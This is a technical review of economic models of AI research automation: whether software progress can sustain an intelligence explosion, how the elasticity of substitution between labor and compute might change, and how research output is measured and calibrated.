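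His inputs grow quickly until 2029, with staff doubling every year and compute rising 2.6-fold, and more slowly afterward. In the median simulation, AI does 99% of AI research by 2032. Most simulations reach 300 to 3,000 times today's research output by 2035.

Compute accounts for more of that increase than labor does. If AI's share of tasks goes from 40% to 99%, each remaining task gets 60 times as many people. With a labor exponent of 0.25, in the middle of Kwa's range, that makes research only 2.8 times as fast. The date of 99% automation depends mainly on β and on how much extra effective compute it takes to automate more tasks.

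The model can't produce a software intelligence explosion with these parameters. With staff and compute fixed, a 1% rise in software efficiency increases the number of people per remaining task by at most 0.67%. With the highest labor exponent, 0.35, this raises the pace of research by at most 0.23%, while the growing difficulty of finding new ideas lowers it by at least 0.3%. Progress in the forecast is fast because the inputs keep growing. Kwa deliberately chose some conservative assumptions, such as no full automation and no substitution between tasks. The model also doesn't treat research taste as a separate skill, and he notes that superhuman taste could make progress faster than it predicts.

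### Two conditions for an explosion

Tadepalli examines whether software could sustain acceleration with fixed compute and a fixed human staff. His model allows more substitution between tasks than Kwa's and tracks how much AI labor is available. Research effort in the model can't exceed the total supply of labor, H + M, or the ceiling set by the tasks that only people can do.

Let A measure how much AI labor a chip supplies, so M is proportional to A, and suppose the human-only share of tasks falls as A^(−μ). Then the first limit eventually rises in proportion to A, and the ceiling rises as A^(μ/(1−σ)). Both have to grow fast enough to overcome the rising difficulty of ideas, so an explosion requires:

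r > 1 and r μ/(1 − σ) > 1

Tadepalli calls these the efficiency and capability conditions. Neither kind of progress can make up for a lack of the other. If only efficiency improves, the AI workforce grows but research is held back by the tasks that people still have to do, while if only capability improves, a fixed AI workforce is spread over more and more tasks.

He estimates the efficiency return by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research staff. Pooling four estimates of algorithmic progress, he finds that the compute needed for the same AI performance falls about 2.5-fold each year. Staff at leading labs grew about 2.4-fold a year. This gives a return of 1.07, barely above the threshold.

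The capability return depends on METR's time horizon, which is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that an AI completes with 50% success. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of its growth to software. To turn a longer horizon into a share of tasks, he assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than the horizon and none of the longer ones. He takes the distribution of task lengths from METR's 96 tasks, which implies that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. This gives a capability return of 3.45, so each doubling of cumulative research effort raises the ceiling about 11-fold.

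Both central estimates are above 1, but the uncertainty is large. The 95% interval is 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random 200,000 times, the results were:

| Conditions met | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both, so an explosion occurs | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

He warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of draws. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while learning σ would remove only 2%. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

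METR's benchmark tasks may not represent researchers' daily work well, but the capability estimate is fairly robust to this kind of error. With σ = 0.61, the estimate stays above 1 even if each doubling of the horizon automates only 30% of the remaining work, the low end of Tadepalli's range. With the same 30% and σ = 0, it falls to about 0.5. Anthropic has sorted its own model research into 378 types of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI has automated each, but it has published only totals. The full list would give a direct measure of f.

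The model omits experiment compute, as Tadepalli acknowledges. If compute is included but held fixed, Ho and Whitfill's Cobb-Douglas correction, with a weight of two thirds on compute, lowers the efficiency return from 1.07 to about 0.3 and the capability return from 3.45 to about 0.85, so neither condition holds any longer.

The model also leaves out full automation. If AI could do every task, the capability condition would disappear, but the efficiency condition would remain. The model treats AI with better research taste than any human only as more efficient at tasks it already does, so it doesn't include an explosion driven by taste either.

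### How fast automation can outrun a bottleneck

Each ceiling applies to a given share of automated tasks, and the ceiling rises as AI automates more tasks. Davidson and colleagues conclude that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough.

The required pace of automation can be modest. With σ = 0.61, automating a fifth of the remaining human tasks each year raises the ceiling 1.77-fold a year. When β = 0.5 and λ = 1, research effort must grow 1.73-fold a year to keep software efficiency tripling annually. The ceiling rises just faster than that, so a lab could maintain the tripling without hiring anyone, as long as AI labor and experiment compute are plentiful. Automating half of the remaining tasks each year would raise the ceiling almost sixfold a year, and progress would speed up. The growth rate will keep rising only if the pace of automation does too,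 which could happen if better AI automates the next tasks sooner.

The list of tasks can also get longer. Trammell and Korinek note that technology has historically created new work while automating old work, so extrapolating from today's list may greatly underestimate how far away full automation is. At an AI lab, new human tasks are likely to include checking research done by AI. Trammell and Korinek think new tasks can only delay full automation, since machines with all human abilities could do them too. Fast automation also doesn't speed up a compute-heavy task unless AI finds a way to learn the same thing with a smaller experiment or none.

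### The weak-links case for slow effects

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, argue that automation will accelerate growth only slowly. They call tasks weak links because the scarcest ones limit total output, and they set σ at 0.3. Infinite productivity in everything the software industry does, which is about 2% of the economy, would raise output by less than 2%. Infinite productivity in all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, would raise output by less than a fifth. These figures assume that nothing else changes, so the people whose work AI takes over don't move to other tasks. If people and other resources could move freely, the gain from automating cognitive work would be 78%.

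Their historical evidence covers the US private business sector from 1950 to 2023. If the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity would have been lost, even with the same improvements in machines. Most of the benefit came from using fast-improving machines for more tasks. This supports Benjamin Jones's emphasis on the share of tasks automated over the quality of the machines.

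The data behind this are weak. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool how many tasks each industry had automated, and they call the measurement heroic. In their main estimate, machine productivity grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than labor productivity. If the true rate of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, that lower bound drops to 0.1 points.

They then simulate a future in which research also benefits from automation. If machines keep improving at the private business sector's historical pace, growth reaches only about 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above the current trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth becomes explosive, but incomes don't become infinite until around 2060, because the explosion can't happen until machines can do the last human tasks.

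Growth in these simulations is slow because σ is low and the remaining tasks take time to automate, not because ideas are scarce. Measured by machine productivity, the return to research is about 1.4 in the first case and 3.3 in the second, higher than many estimates for AI software. Bayesian Investor's blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) disputes the timing of automation. The faster simulation has growth of 13% a year by 2040, whereas the blogger expects earlier automation to raise it to at least 30%.

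The simulations are less informative about a single lab. Jones and Tonetti assume that research uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, so tasks such as electrical repairs and kindergarten teaching hold back research in their model until they are automated. An AI lab needs little of either to test a new algorithm. But it does need chips, and making more of them involves factories, power plants and construction, where physical work could remain a weak link long after AI can do the research itself.

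## Whether the elasticity of substitution stays fixed

Every forecast that puts labor and compute into a CES function holds the elasticity of substitution, σ, constant however much the inputs change. This causes little error when the inputs change only slightly. But a lab whose labor grew a thousandfold would probably change how it does research, and σ measured under the old methods might not apply to the new ones.

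### Two research methods

Suppose a lab has two ways to find out whether an idea works. The compute-heavy method trains many models and compares them. The labor-heavy method trains only a few, and researchers spend far longer designing and analyzing each run. Both methods need labor and compute in fixed proportions. To produce today's research effort, the compute-heavy method uses today's labor and compute, while the labor-heavy one uses a tenth of the compute and 20 times the labor. With compute fixed, research effort is:

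| Labor | Compute-heavy method | Labor-heavy method | Best mix of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| × 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 1 |
| × 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| × 20 | 1 | 1 | 1.9 |
| × 100 | 1 | 5 | 5.5 |
| × 200 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| × 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

A lab that can use only one method at a time should switch at 20 times today's labor, but one that can mix them should start shifting as soon as it has labor to spare. Although neither method lets labor substitute for compute, a 200-fold rise in labor makes research ten times as productive. Beyond that point, more labor doesn't help until someone finds a method that needs even less compute.

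If each new method again needed a tenth of the compute and 20 times the labor for the same research effort, then with total compute fixed, every 200-fold rise in labor would raise research effort tenfold. Research effort would be roughly proportional to L^0.43, as in a Cobb-Douglas function with a compute weight of 0.57.

Charles Jones, whose 1995 equation describes how ideas get harder to find, built a theory of production on this picture in *The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change* (2004). He treats each technique as a recipe for a particular mix of capital and labor. A recipe works poorly at a very different mix, so firms change recipes when their inputs change.

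The same reasoning works for research. Let c be the research effort a method yields per unit of compute, and h the effort it yields per unit of labor. Suppose c and h are independent random draws from Pareto distributions, so the chance of a draw above some high value falls as a power of that value, with exponent u for c and v for h. A method can produce research effort R if c is at least R/K and h is at least R/L. The probability of both is proportional to:

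(R/K)^(−u) × (R/L)^(−v) = K^u L^v R^(−(u+v))

With N methods to choose from, the best one produces roughly the R at which N times this probability equals 1. Solving for R shows that it is proportional to:

(N K^u L^v)^(1/(u+v))

This is a Cobb-Douglas function, with a compute weight of u/(u + v). Jones also simulated about 500 recipes at a time, each with a σ of 0.5. He estimated an exponent on capital of 0.325, close to the one third his theory predicts.

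This result is sensitive to the assumption that the two draws are independent, which *A New Class of Production Functions* (Growiec 2006) drops. If recipes that use capital well also tend to use labor well, σ stays below 1 even after firms choose the best recipe. With completely rigid recipes and both Pareto exponents equal to 5, a rank correlation of only 0.05 lowers σ to 0.67. In a research production function with equal weights, this σ brings back a ceiling of 4. Growiec knows of no evidence on the actual correlation.

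### How fast a lab can change its methods

Jones (2003), in *Growth, Capital Shares, and a New Perspective on Production Functions*, combines low substitution in the short run with Cobb-Douglas in the long run. For research, his formula becomes:

R = [a (K/K\*)^ρ + (1 − a) (L/L\*)^ρ]^(1/ρ) × K\*^a L\*^(1−a)

K\* and L\* are the amounts of compute and labor that suit the lab's current methods. In the short run they are fixed, and a negative ρ limits what extra labor can add. In the long run, the lab adopts methods that suit the inputs it has, so the bracket equals 1 and only the Cobb-Douglas part remains.

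With a = 0.5, ρ = −0.4 and fixed compute, a thousandfold increase in labor makes research 4.9 times as fast before the lab adapts its methods. The speedup rises to 18-fold once the methods suit 32 times the original amount of labor, and to 32-fold once they are fully adapted. *Appropriate Technology and Balanced Growth* (Leon-Ledesma and Satchi, 2019) shows that when changing technology is costly, the long-run elasticity of substitution is always higher than the short-run elasticity.

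Energy is a real-world example. Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2021), in *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity*, find that the US economy could hardly replace energy with other inputs in the short run. But energy-saving technology began improving rapidly after the oil shocks of the 1970s, which implies significant substitution in the long run.

Forethought suggests that a lab with fast-thinking AI researchers could reorganize in days or weeks instead of years or decades. That seems optimistic if the delay comes from testing. Before a lab relies on a method that uses fewer experiments, it has to check the method's answers against full experiments. If the check requires 200 test runs and the lab's chips can do ten a week, it will take 20 weeks however fast the researchers think.

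The number of such methods is also unclear. Besides smaller and better-designed experiments, Forethought lists improving the software that lets existing models use tools and using models to produce better training data. It argues that only one of these methods needs to avoid the compute bottleneck, since the lab will use whichever works best.

Suppose 10% of today's progress comes from a route that needs no extra compute and speeds up in proportion to the square root of labor. The other 90% follows a CES function with a = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4. With a thousand times the labor, total progress is 7.5 times as fast, and the first route provides less than half of it. With a million times the labor, progress is 105 times as fast, almost entirely because of the first route.

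This calculation assumes that progress on one route can make up for a lack of progress on the others. Cunningham and colleagues give a counterexample in which a model needs two processes that each use half of its compute, so eliminating the compute used by one only halves the total. Some improvements also have a natural limit. Code that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. They therefore expect "growth spurts" that end when the easy part is done.

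### When the easy substitutions run out

A lab will probably make the easiest substitutions first, for example by having researchers cancel experiments that would have taught them little. It can cancel those experiments only once, so substitution may get harder as labor grows. In the example with two methods, suppose a third method again cuts compute to a tenth but needs 200 times as much labor as the second, instead of 20 times. The next tenfold gain in research effort then takes 2,000 times the labor, and labor's average elasticity falls from 0.43 to 0.30.

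Whitfill and Wu estimate a lower σ for computing operations from 2020 onward, which would fit such a decline, but the standard errors are so large that the drop could easily be chance.

A varying σ is also awkward to work with. Growiec derives one production function in which σ changes with capital per worker, and the formula for that σ fills more than 11 pages.

### Three explanations for one speedup

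Suppose a lab's labor rises tenfold while its compute stays fixed, and research becomes 3.2 times as fast. A CES function with a = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4 had predicted only 2.4. One explanation is that σ has risen from 0.71 to 1. Another is that AI now does some tasks that used to need experiments, such as predicting the results of simple tests, which has lowered the compute weight, a, to 0.39. Or the lab may have adopted a method suited to ten times the labor, with a and σ unchanged. All three fit the observation, but they give different forecasts:

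| What changed | Compute's elasticity now | Research effort at 1,000 × labor | At unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ rose to 1 | 0.50 | 32 | no limit |
| a fell to 0.39 | 0.61 | 8.5 | 11 |
| New method, then no further change | 0.50 | 12 | 18 |

If the cost-share rule holds, the change in a would be visible in the lab's budget. To tell a higher σ from a new method, the lab would have to increase its labor again before it could adapt its methods. Another tenfold increase in labor would speed up research 3.2-fold if σ is 1, but only 2.4-fold if the lab had changed its method and σ had stayed the same.

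In Tadepalli's task model, automation changes only the weights, so σ between tasks stays the same. In estimates based on real data, a change in the weights is easy to confuse with a change in σ. Citing the economist Pol Antràs, Jones notes that estimates of σ near 1 typically come from studies that follow an economy over time and ignore technological change, and that this omission pushes the estimate toward 1.

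### Ten doublings from one

Forethought objects that economists often estimate substitution from data in which the ratio of labor to capital varies only about twofold. A thousandfold rise in labor is about ten doublings, so such data cover only about one of the ten. Forethought also knows of no good empirical case for the CES form, which economists use because it is mathematically convenient.

In the two-method example, extrapolation can fail in both directions. Between 1 and 2 times today's labor, the best mix raises research effort by less than 5%, so an analyst would conclude that labor can hardly replace compute and would miss the tenfold gain at 200 times. Between 100 and 200 times today's labor, research effort rises by 83%. An analyst with only those data would expect large gains to continue, but the gains stop beyond that range.

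Labs may soon have data from a wider range of input ratios. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research compute used to run coding AIs internally had grown 100-fold in six months. The share probably started tiny, and people still supplied much of the labor. Even so, we could learn more about σ from a record of how OpenAI's research pace changed over those months than from another study of factories.

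Unlimited labor could in principle replace compute entirely. In an example that Forethought credits to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, an infinite number of AI researchers do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads, so they need no chips for experiments. Strictly speaking, then, there can't be a ceiling on what unlimited labor can achieve.

Doing an experiment's arithmetic by hand has no practical use, as Forethought acknowledges. At one operation per second, an experiment with 10^20 operations would take about three trillion worker-years. AI systems that do research also run on chips, and a large language model typically uses billions of operations to write one digit. A lab would get far more arithmetic by using those chips for the experiment directly.

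### A cap on labor but not on compute

A CES function with σ below 1 caps what compute can do alone as well as what labor can, and Kwa considers a low cap on compute implausible. One reader of Forethought's argument proposed an asymmetric alternative, in which more compute always speeds up progress but labor can multiply the pace only up to a cap. One way to write it is:

R = K^q × M(L)

Here q is compute's elasticity. M(L) equals 1 today and levels off as labor grows. If M(L) is [0.5 + 0.5 L^(−0.3)]^(−1/0.3), it levels off at about 10. While compute is fixed, this model exactly matches a CES function with a = 0.5 and ρ = −0.3.

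If labor and compute both rise 100-fold, labor's elasticity stays at 0.5 in the CES function, because the mix hasn't changed. In the asymmetric model it falls to 0.2, and it keeps falling toward zero as both inputs grow. The asymmetric model therefore implies that labor eventually becomes worthless however much compute there is, which is hard to believe. It might be true if researchers can learn nothing about large models from very small experiments and if there is a limit to how well anyone can design an experiment.

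The asymmetric model fits the budgets of AI labs. As a lab hires, labor's elasticity falls while compute's stays the same, so the lab should spend a growing share of its budget on compute, even if compute gets cheaper. A CES function with σ below 1 predicts that compute's share should shrink as it gets cheaper, when compute is measured in raw computing operations.

### Measuring only today's elasticity

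Cunningham and colleagues leave the production function unspecified because they think too little is known about its shape. They argue that "the only thing we need to know" is one elasticity, namely how much faster algorithms improve when AI becomes slightly more capable. Labs could measure this elasticity without knowing the rest of the function, for example by running a randomized trial that gives some researchers a better model.

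This would help show whether progress can sustain its own acceleration now, but not for how long. With a = 0.5, λ = 1 and β = 0.3, a lab passes the test today whether ρ is 0 or −0.4, but progress keeps accelerating only if ρ is 0.

Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that their elasticity will probably change and that substitution between labor and compute controls how fast it falls. They leave directed technical change for future work. This is research aimed at saving a particular input, for example by finding methods that need fewer experiments. Tadepalli instead derives his elasticities from a model of tasks, which takes more assumptions but makes better use of historical data.

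Repeated measurements could track a changing elasticity if labor grew gradually. But if full automation multiplied a lab's labor a thousandfold within weeks, the last measurement before the jump would be little help in predicting the pace of research after it.

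## Choosing what counts as research output

Every estimate of the return to research, r, needs a measure of research progress, and the choice of measure can decide the result. Tadepalli's efficiency return of 1.07 comes from pooling four estimates of efficiency growth. Taken one at a time, with the same growth in research staff, they give very different returns:

| What becomes more efficient | Yearly gain | Implied r |
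|---|---|---|
| Running a language model, at a fixed score on science questions | 3.2× | 1.4 |
| Pretraining a language model | 2.7× | 1.2 |
| Training an image classifier | 2.5× | 1.1 |
| Pretraining, counting only gains that don't depend on scale | 1.1× | 0.1 |

The first three suggest that each doubling of research effort more than doubles efficiency. The last suggests that progress would nearly stop without more compute.

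### The candidates

Software efficiency, A, usually means training efficiency, the reduction in compute needed for the final training run. This leaves out the compute needed to run the finished model, which determines how many AI researchers a lab can operate.

For that purpose inference efficiency is the better measure, but outsiders have to infer it from prices. Tadepalli cites estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score falls 9-fold to 900-fold a year. Much of this decline comes from cheaper hardware and changes in pricing. The 3.2-fold estimate corrects for hardware and covers only open-weight models. Labs can also cut the compute needed to run a model about tenfold by training it with 10 to 100 times as much compute, but a lab with fixed compute can't keep doing that.

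Effective compute is training compute, T, multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, A. If A triples and T rises 4.5-fold, effective compute rises 13.5-fold. It helps predict how capable the next model will be, but it doesn't measure research output alone, because it also rises when a lab just buys more chips.

A capability index combines many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to the formula:

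score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(c − d)))

Here c is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty and s is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when c equals d. Most models share several benchmarks with others, so the fit gives comparable capability estimates even for two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. But one number can't describe every skill. For example, Anthropic's models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

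METR's time horizon uses a more intuitive unit, hours of human work, but its tasks are scored automatically and clearly defined, unlike much real work. Like the index, the horizon rises with training compute.

Papers, code changes and, in other industries, patents are quick to count. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days, up from about 2% a year earlier. This fourfold rise in large pieces of work needn't mean a fourfold rise in progress.

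Economic value is the output measure furthest from research, and it depends on how quickly firms adopt AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of over 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. If A tripled annually, it rose 27-fold over that period. AI companies' revenue is an incomplete measure of economic value because it leaves out much of the benefit to users.

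### Changing the units

Some of these measures are roughly powers of one another. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates that a 1% rise in effective compute raises the time horizon by about 0.45%. With training compute fixed, the horizon is therefore proportional to A^0.45.

Suppose more generally that B = A^k. By the chain rule:

dB/dt = k A^(k−1) dA/dt

Putting in Jones's equation, dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β), and then replacing A with B^(1/k) gives:

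dB/dt = kδ R^λ A^(k−β) = kδ R^λ B^(1−β/k)

This is Jones's equation with the same λ but a difficulty exponent of β/k, so the return to research is λ/(β/k), or k times r.

If r is 2 when the output is A, it is 0.9 when the output is the time horizon, B. The lower value doesn't mean that progress must slow down, because the usual threshold of 1 applies only when AI labor rises in proportion to output. If labor is proportional to A, it is proportional to B^(1/k), so a 1% longer horizon goes with 2.2% more AI researchers. The strength of the full loop is r multiplied by labor's response to output and by labor's elasticity, e. This is 2 × 1 × e when the output is A and 0.9 × 2.2 × e when it is the horizon, which are equal apart from rounding.

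Cunningham and colleagues note that the size of the unit doesn't affect the conclusion of their own test either. The test requires research effort to rise by about 15% for each point on Epoch AI's index. If the points were half as large, it would require a rise of about 7.7% per point.

### Acceleration of what?

A capability index behaves like the logarithm of A rather than a power of A. If A grows exponentially, tripling every year from 1 to 3, 9 and 27, its natural logarithm grows linearly, by about 1.1 a year.

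The two can even seem to disagree about whether progress is speeding up. This is what happens if research effort is frozen, β is 0.5 and A initially grows at a rate that would triple it in a year:

| Year | A at year's end | Added to A | Multiple of last year's A | Added to log A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 0.46 |

Each year A rises by more than the year before, but its percentage growth rate falls. Self-sustaining acceleration requires that rate to keep rising, which appears as an upward-bending line on a logarithmic index.

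Percentage growth in the index itself has no meaning, because its zero point is arbitrary. Ho and colleagues give GPT-4.5 a score of 2.09 and GPT-5 a score of 2.65, a rise of 27%. Adding 1 to every model's score and every benchmark's difficulty would fit the data equally well, but the rise would then be 18%.

The best models improved by about 0.55 points a year. When Ho and colleagues fitted a trend with one change of slope, the change fell in April 2024, and the pace rose from 0.35 to 0.69 points a year. Converted to time horizons by their method, growth rose from 3.7-fold to 13-fold a year. Training compute was growing too, so this isn't evidence of faster software progress alone. Their method also found an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none.

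### From 3 to 60 times a year

Estimates of algorithmic progress differ partly because they cover different stages of development. During pretraining, a model learns from large amounts of text. Post-training then improves its reasoning and usefulness.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) describes two ways to estimate progress. The first is to pick a capability level and fit a line to the compute used by models that reach it, which falls over time. Few models reach any given level, so these lines are unreliable, and one implied a 30,000-fold gain per year. The second is to fit a statistical model of performance, compute and time, as in Ho's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, the source of the widely used threefold figure. That model assumes that all labs have equally good software at any given time. According to one critique, the true growth rate could be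 as little as a ninth of the estimate.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon* allows a different calculation. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows at a continuous rate of 1.19 a year. Dividing by 0.45 gives a growth rate of 2.64 for effective compute. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, a rate of 1.50, software accounts for the remaining 1.14, or about threefold growth a year. The paper's own estimate is 3.5-fold.

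Ho and colleagues used three families of Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, to find how many index points extra compute adds. They then converted the remaining improvement at the frontier into an equivalent amount of compute. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) instead drew a line through the models that reached each capability level with the least compute.

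| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho's language-model study | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | about 3× | 1.8–6.3× |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon* | All training | 3.5× | 2–37× |
| Ho and colleagues | Progress on the capability index | 6× | 1–50× |
| Epoch AI's best guess | All training | 10× | 2–50× |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | | 16–60× |

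MIRI's figure is probably too high for a lab at the frontier, because a follower can train on a leading model's output without the leader's compute appearing in the follower's total. This technique is called distillation. In an early case, a small model kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three sources that agree much more closely, with halving times of six to eight months. But one covers pretraining, another covers inference, and the third is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, so their agreement is weak evidence for any single rate.

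If research effort grows 3.2-fold a year, as Ho and Whitfill estimate for OpenAI, r is about 0.95 with threefold annual progress and about 2 with tenfold. But if compute is fixed and has a weight of two thirds, even tenfold progress gives an effective return of only 0.66, which is below the threshold of 1.

Epoch AI points out that a rate of 10 implies a millionfold gain over the roughly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, though the two models' algorithms don't look that different. It suggests two explanations: some methods help more at larger scale, and training data have improved.

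### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the first explanation by training small language models, removing improvements one at a time and measuring how much more compute the models then needed. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. All the changes together, including the move from the older LSTM design to the transformer, gave a 7.9-fold gain, less than the 21.7-fold gain expected from multiplying the separate gains.

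They then trained both designs at several sizes, and the transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold. Extrapolating to the compute of 2023 gives a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. The transformer and a better balance between model size and data, which both help more at large scale, account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

The largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that the results are extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude of compute. A small error in the measured slopes could change the total considerably. The finding that the advantage grows with scale is more reliable than the figure of 3,360.

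The choice of output measure matters for r because growing compute can look like successful research. Suppose a lab adopts the transformer and never makes another discovery, but its training compute, T, rises 4.1-fold a year. If the transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM is proportional to T^0.35, efficiency measured against the LSTM still rises 1.64-fold a year. If research effort grows 3.2-fold a year, the usual calculation gives r = 0.4, even though the true return is zero.

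Gundlach and colleagues found almost exactly this pattern. They considered a series of ever larger transformers with one further improvement, an architecture that uses only part of the network at a time. The series progresses by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary transformers stays constant at twofold.

Measured efficiency can also understate research progress. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability is T multiplied by the smaller of A and T. With T fixed at 10, raising A from 2 to 10 increases capability from 20 to 100, but raising it further adds nothing. An analyst who divides capability by compute to calculate efficiency would conclude that research had stopped, even if labs were still finding algorithms that would help once they had more chips. Such algorithms may also be hard to find without those chips. Josephson reports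 in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the improvements with the largest effects at scale take the most compute to discover and validate.

### Gains from better data

In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Millidge objects to calling everything that compute doesn't explain "algorithmic progress". An experiment described in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* supports him at small scale. Patel and Han trained models with each year's public recipes and data from 2019 to 2025. At their largest budget, 10^19 operations, better data gave a 12-fold gain and better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. Together they gave about a 15-fold gain, or 1.57-fold a year, much less than the 44-fold gain expected from multiplying the two.

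The balance may differ at the frontier. Small models have little capacity, so careful data selection helps them more. Many advances in model design mainly made larger training runs possible.

Counting data gains as research output can inflate r. Most of the newer datasets in the experiment are better selections from the same web pages, and labs can't repeat that kind of gain forever. On a logarithmic scale, data account for about two thirds of the separate gains. If that share applied to OpenAI and none of it could continue, r would fall from 0.96 to about 0.33. That is pessimistic, because automated researchers could test new ways to select or generate data.

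The second problem is that estimates of research effort usually count only staff and compute, leaving out the billions of dollars AI companies spend on data. If data spending grew faster than staff and compute, research effort grew faster than estimated, and r is lower than the estimates suggest.

### Matching the output to the question

Inference efficiency at a fixed quality of work is the right variable for estimating how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can run. Time horizon is the right one for predicting when AI could complete month-long projects, and economic value is the right one for estimating effects on living standards. A capability index can show whether overall progress has sped up, if analysts compare points gained per year.

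The question of whether software can sustain its own acceleration is harder to match to an output variable. Training efficiency works if it measures new discoveries at the scale available to the lab, compared with the lab's own recent methods. The feedback to labor must use the same units, or separate equations must link efficiency to capability. Some economists prefer separate equations because efficiency and capability can grow at different rates.

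Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider requiring companies to report improvements in algorithmic efficiency, which could help detect an intelligence explosion as it begins. If a company reported only a single yearly multiple, the source of the improvement would be unclear. Cunningham and colleagues ask for estimates at several scales, which a lab could produce by training models with last year's recipe and this year's at each of several compute budgets. If the gap between the recipes is the same at every budget, progress at that lab depends less on growing compute than the historical record implies.

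## Separating research results from model capability

A better training algorithm can't do research by itself. A lab first has to train a model with it, and only then can that model help find the next algorithm. Some recent models therefore use two production steps. The first is Jones's equation, in which research effort, R, raises software efficiency, A. In the second, software efficiency and training compute, T, determine how capable a model is, C:

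C = F(A × T)

The loop closes because research effort depends on C as well as on human staff and experiment compute. Cunningham and colleagues built the most developed model of this kind and tried to work out whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself.

### Following a 1% gain around the loop

Suppose A rises by 1% while compute and human staff stay the same. Capability rises by θ%, where θ is its elasticity with respect to A. If each 1% of capability raises research effort by h%, research effort rises by hθ%. That speeds up progress by λhθ%, while the growing difficulty of new ideas slows it by β%. Growth accelerates if λhθ is greater than β, which is the same as:

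r × h × θ > 1

In a one-step model with compute fixed, labor is proportional to A, and labor's elasticity, e, takes the place of hθ. If h and θ never changed, the one-step and two-step models would give the same forecast. But a one-step model can't represent AI researchers improving because a lab bought more training compute. It also leaves out the possibility that better algorithms eventually stop making models more capable, which would appear in the two-step model as a falling θ.

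### The 15% threshold and the 9% estimate

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, with C defined as e^ECI, so h is roughly the percentage gain in research effort from one more point. They set r to 1 because software efficiency, research staff and experiment compute have each grown about threefold a year. A regression of index scores on the logarithm of training compute gives θ = 6.5. The condition is then 1 × 6.5 × h > 1, so h must exceed 0.154, or about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so by this calculation Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

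To estimate the actual value of h, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies hadn't conclusively found any gain from AI in engineering work. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic staff surveyed for the Mythos Preview system card reported a fourfold productivity gain. Dividing the log of that gain by 16 points gives h = ln 4 / 16 = 0.087, or about 9% per point.

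The strength of the whole loop is then 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56, a little over half the value required for self-sustaining acceleration. With staff and compute fixed and β = 0.5, each doubling of software efficiency would take about 16% longer than the one before.

### How easily the comparison changes

In a METR (2026) research note, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. Changing one input at a time shows how loose it is:

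| Change to the calibration | Threshold for h | Estimate of h |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.154 | 0.087 |
| Software efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold | 0.073 | 0.087 |
| AI researchers take 5% of the research budget, and their compute grows 100-fold in six months | 0.21 | 0.087 |
| The fourfold gain applies only to labor, with an exponent of 0.55 | 0.154 | 0.048 |
| Research as a whole goes twice as fast | 0.154 | 0.043 |
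| The gain per point rose steadily from zero | 0.154 | 0.173 at the end |

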